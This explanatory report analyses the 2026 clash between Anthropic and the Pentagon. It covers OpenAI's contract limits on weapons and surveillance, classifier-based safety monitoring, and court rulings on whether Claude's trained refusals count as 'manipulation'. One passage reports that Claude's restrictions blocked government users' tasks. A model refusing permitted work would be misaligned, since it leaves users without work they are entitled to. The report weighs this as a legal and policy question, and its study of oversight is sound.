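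The published text of OpenAI's agreement begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, so any protection has to come from later clauses.

The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of them requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same kind of condition. Another sentence cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in an autonomous system.

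The February text requires intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and with several statutes, orders and directives. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) "as consistent with these authorities". It also excludes use for domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits it.

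On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a plainer rule against "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. They specified that the rule prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave open what happens when the military collects information on Americans while pursuing someone else, an issue Warren later asked about.

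### A ban tied to the law and an independent ban

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records for everyone in an American city and wants a model to list the residents who regularly visit a foreign consulate. Its lawyers conclude that current law allows this without a warrant.

Under OpenAI's February text, the lawyers' conclusion is nearly enough to allow the search, because the clause requires the office to comply with the law and the office is complying. Anthropic's ban covers the search whatever the lawyers conclude, because it is mass surveillance of Americans, so the office would need Anthropic to change the contract. OpenAI's March text also seems to prohibit the search, because the office would be deliberately tracking people with purchased data. A government lawyer could argue that the March rule bans only unlawful surveillance because it begins "Consistent with applicable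 laws," but its explicit mention of purchased data makes that argument hard to sustain. If Congress loosened the surveillance laws, the February ban would cover less, while Anthropic's would stay the same.

OpenAI therefore obtained something close to an independent ban on surveillance, but the March additions did not change the weapons clause. If the Pentagon changed its policy to no longer require human control of some class of drone, that clause would appear to allow OpenAI's models to direct those drones.

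OpenAI disagrees, saying the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) points to the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". Applicable law would normally mean the law in force at the time of use. The human-control clause has no date, and the only dated reference, to the 2023 directive, is in the sentence about testing. Even if the contract does freeze the directive, the Pentagon still decides how much human judgment is "appropriate". The unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

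### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI also relies on controls outside the wording of its agreement. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on such devices. The restriction is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected or a system in which a model in a data center picks the targets and passes them on.

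OpenAI says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs around the model. These include classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited uses. OpenAI says it can update them and use them to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it is not supplying "guardrails off" models, which is one reason the dispute over the "minimal refusal rates" clause matters.

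If this description is accurate, OpenAI can see and interrupt far more of the military's use than Anthropic ever could. That is odd, because the Pentagon justified designating Anthropic partly by citing the danger that a supplier could interfere with operations. Amodei, however, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. It is hard to judge who is right, because the clauses that OpenAI published do not cover the safety stack and the government redacted the contract's section on system oversight.

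OpenAI will also send engineers with security clearances to work alongside government users, and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These employees might notice misuse that a classifier misses, but OpenAI has not said whether they could stop it. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to terminate the contract.

### The May agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would deploy AI on its classified networks: AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), so some accounts give seven companies and others eight. The official announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now names all eight. xAI, which had already made a deal for classified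 use in February, is listed as SpaceX because SpaceX had absorbed it. Neither Anthropic nor Meta is on the list.

The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for networks that hold the most sensitive secrets. The companies do not all supply the same thing. Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, and Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. Some of the eight companies already had contracts on May 1, while others were still finalizing the details. The Pentagon did not announce what it would pay, if anything, or when the models would be available.

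Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In March he had said he wanted to give all the labs exactly the same terms, but the Pentagon has not published the agreements, so it is unclear whether the other companies got anything like OpenAI's March additions. Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full text of the agreements and to say whether he had offered any of the eight companies terms he had not offered Anthropic.

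The government had not cut off Anthropic entirely. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, and by May the NSA was reportedly using it.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon said that by May 2026, 1.3 million of its personnel had used the platform, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents, and that many tasks now took days instead of months. Hegseth's strategy had aimed to reach all three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level.

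Warren objected that the Pentagon was citing the amount of use as evidence of success. Use may also have been fairly light. If "tens of millions" of prompts means 50 million, the average user wrote fewer than 40 in five months. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform.

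## Courts, Congress and the case for and against defense work

Hegseth based his formal determination of March 3 on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a Pentagon procurement law. Challenges under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25.

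### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Under either statute, officials must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The definitions of the risk differ by a few words:

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
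| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology and the data on it |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Congress wrote the older provision in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to fit into that description. It fits more easily into the 2018 law, which does not require the danger to come from an adversary.

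### Lin's ruling: retaliation

On March 26, Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions. Her final ruling in August rested mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for what they say.

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" business problem to an unacceptable threat during the negotiations, partly because it was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". By August the government had largely abandoned its technical case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that only "trust" still distinguished Anthropic from its rivals, and that the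 government's distrust came largely from the company's public criticism. The government also cited Amodei's leaked memo attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI, but the article publishing it appeared on March 4, the day after Hegseth made his determination.

Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that nothing in the record showed which milder measures it had considered. Hegseth's post had forbidden contractors to do any business with Anthropic, which she found § 3252 does not let a defense secretary do. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers. Lin canceled the designation and issued a permanent injunction, according to Techdirt, a technology policy site. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and noted that nobody disputed its freedom to choose another supplier.

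### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: what Anthropic does, not why

The D.C. Circuit had leaned toward the government early, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

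In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" in its dictionary sense, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes both definitions in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and objects that neither requires a bad motive. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks meets both definitions, because it is arranging how the product works so as to withhold some functions. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

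The D.C. Circuit cited Anthropic's own descriptions of its safety training as evidence. The company trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles and to refuse requests such as help making biological weapons. The judges added that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the question raised about its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

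Lin had read much of the same evidence differently. The refusals she examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude, and the two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The point is fair, since the military wants new models within 30 days of release. But every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition covers all the labs and leaves officials to decide which to exclude.

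The courts do not strictly contradict each other on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252 and said the 2018 law was broader. They disagree about free speech. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The timing supports the majority. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the term, and he would probably not have designated Anthropic if it had signed before the deadline. But Anthropic's refusal better explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude than why it would call the company a security threat, and Michael listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among his reasons. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which included insults about a "woke company" and its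 "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713.

On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic after acting because it needed to act quickly. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on June 3. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, since Anthropic had made its case and lost. That reasoning is less reassuring because Hegseth had publicly called the decision "final" in February.

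### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, as Whitford (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. In her dissent she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. In a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she argued, it means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the reverse of her position.)

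Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her reading makes better sense of the list as a whole. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010, but that phrase concerns who might tamper with a product and does little to define tampering. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

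On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

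By November 20, the court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts gives the judges another reason to take this one.

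### What remains in force

The exclusion under § 4713 still stands, so the Pentagon can refuse to contract with Anthropic and can bar its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling removed the § 3252 designation. She also found that Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic were unlawful. A defense contractor can therefore use Claude for its commercial customers.

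Indirect uses are less certain. In the California case, the Justice Department said a contractor could still use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That assurance covered only the § 3252 designation, and the department added that the Pentagon could forbid such use by other means.

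### What Congress could change

Congress can rewrite the laws that both courts were interpreting, and it can set its own limits on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on AI and autonomous weapons into its defense bill for fiscal 2027, and a bipartisan bill from October 2026 addresses oversight of commercial models. The committee's rules will become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs them.

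A statute requiring human control of certain weapons would be firmer than Directive 3000.09 and would give the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract a firmer basis. A law against buying Americans' location data without a warrant would narrow what "all lawful uses" permits for every lab, including any that negotiated no limits of their own.

Legislation would also address the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic, that company executives should not decide these questions. But Congress moves slowly, and a rule written around the weaknesses of today's models could soon be out of date.

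Replacing "any person" with "an adversary" in the § 4713 designation power would make the two statutes consistent and protect suppliers that negotiate openly. It would also require officials to show that a supplier is hostile, rather than merely suspect it, before excluding it.

### Foreign rivals and willing replacements

Few people on either side of the lawsuits think the military should do without advanced AI. Clegg at Meta, and Hassabis and Manyika at Google, justified their companies' policy changes by arguing that democracies must lead. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supports all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions. Even after the designation, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition, and agreed with the Pentagon on "the urgency of applying AI across the government".

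Amodei replies to the simplest version of this argument that democracies can also misuse AI. In a January 2026 essay that Lin quoted, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If democracies should lead because they limit their governments' power, then competition with China is a poor reason to drop those limits. It is a better reason to supply models in general, and it also counts against the designation, which deprived the military of the only model then on its classified networks. Michael would answer that depending on one supplier was a weakness, and the eight agreements of May did reduce that dependence.

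Another common argument is that refusing achieves nothing because somebody else will take the work. Clegg made a version of this argument for open models. The record mostly supports it. Palantir took over Project Maven when Google left, and OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

But if the Pentagon can easily replace a careful lab, that lab has little leverage to insist on conditions once it has joined. Anthropic had more leverage than most because Claude was hard to remove, but that advantage shrank as rivals gained access to the same networks. The argument from replacement therefore works only if a careful lab would do something that its replacement would not, such as win limits that last.

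### Whether taking part lets a lab set limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that defense work gives a lab influence over how the government uses its models. Anthropic worked for the Pentagon with its two restrictions in place until their relationship broke down, and OpenAI obtained a rule against tracking Americans with purchased data. A lab that refused defense work would not have obtained either set of limits.

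Techdirt takes the opposite view, citing a partial transcript of an early March staff meeting, reported by CNBC. In it, Altman told OpenAI's employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the operation in Venezuela, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". Techdirt considers this a bigger problem than any contract wording, because it lets Hegseth decide how the military uses the technology.

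Altman's position is closer to Anthropic's than the criticism implies. Amodei had also written that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Both companies claim a say over categories of use, which they settle in advance, but say they have none over individual missions. They disagree about how much those categories should depend on current law.

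Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, denies that a supplier should have even that much say. He filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees that national security must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have.

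This is a good argument for the Pentagon to refuse such terms and buy elsewhere, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker argument for a designation. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, though, the Pentagon can accept a limit at signing and later use it as grounds for excluding the supplier, so suppliers can safely rely on negotiated limits only while officials tolerate them.

### Reliability

Amodei bases his case against fully autonomous weapons on the errors current models make. The D.C. Circuit said that if Claude were used this way, it would identify an object as a military target, decide that the criteria for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. A mistake at either of the first two steps could kill the wrong people, and nobody would be in a position to catch it.

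Michael answers that people may be too slow to stop a swarm of drones. The Pentagon can also test models for reliability. Its tests of new Claude models use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of other models and people. Comparing models with people is sensible because soldiers misidentify targets too. But good average results on prepared prompts are weak evidence of how a model will perform in rare situations or against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, and many copies of one model can repeat the same mistake.

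How much this objection matters depends on the task. Errors are more acceptable in a system that shoots down incoming drones over open water than in one that chooses human targets in a city. The objection also weakens as models improve.

His objection to mass surveillance is also partly about reliability, since Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But most of it concerns what a reliable model could do. A model that made no mistakes would be better at combining purchased records into a picture of someone's life, so this part of the objection grows stronger as models improve.

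### Independence and employees

Critics such as Khlaaf fear that military customers gradually change a lab's standards, until it asks only whether a use is legal and not whether it is safe. OpenAI and Google both dropped explicit bans before signing their Pentagon agreements, which fits this account, although both gave other reasons. Anthropic is a counterexample because it kept two limits at considerable cost, but it could afford to lose direct Pentagon revenue, which was a tiny share of its income. Hegseth's attempt to cut it off from every company that does business with the military was a graver threat than losing that revenue.

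The D.C. Circuit's reasoning adds to the worry about safety commitments. If training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it, a lab with defense customers has a reason to train fewer refusals into the models it sells them, and may drop useful ones to avoid a dispute.

Employees have less influence over these choices than Google's staff had over Project Maven in 2018. In March 2026 a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, took the unusual step of filing a court brief supporting a competitor, and they filed again in April. OpenAI's management had also opposed the designation, so its staff were not necessarily at odds with their employer on that issue. Google still signed up for classified work, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company the employees had supported.

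### Secrecy

The Brennan Center and Senator Warren argue that outsiders cannot hold anyone responsible for military AI if they cannot see the contracts, the tests or the uses. The Pentagon has legitimate reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew which model picks out targets, and how it fails, could exploit that. Congress's defense committees can receive classified information withheld from the public, but this helps only if officials tell them something useful. When Hegseth notified the committees of Anthropic's designation, his letters did not describe what less intrusive measures he had considered.

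The lawsuits have revealed far more, including Michael's memorandum, months of emails between him and Amodei, and how little of Claude's use Anthropic could see. This became public because a supplier sued its customer. The eight companies with agreements for classified networks have little reason to sue, and even less since the D.C. Circuit's ruling.
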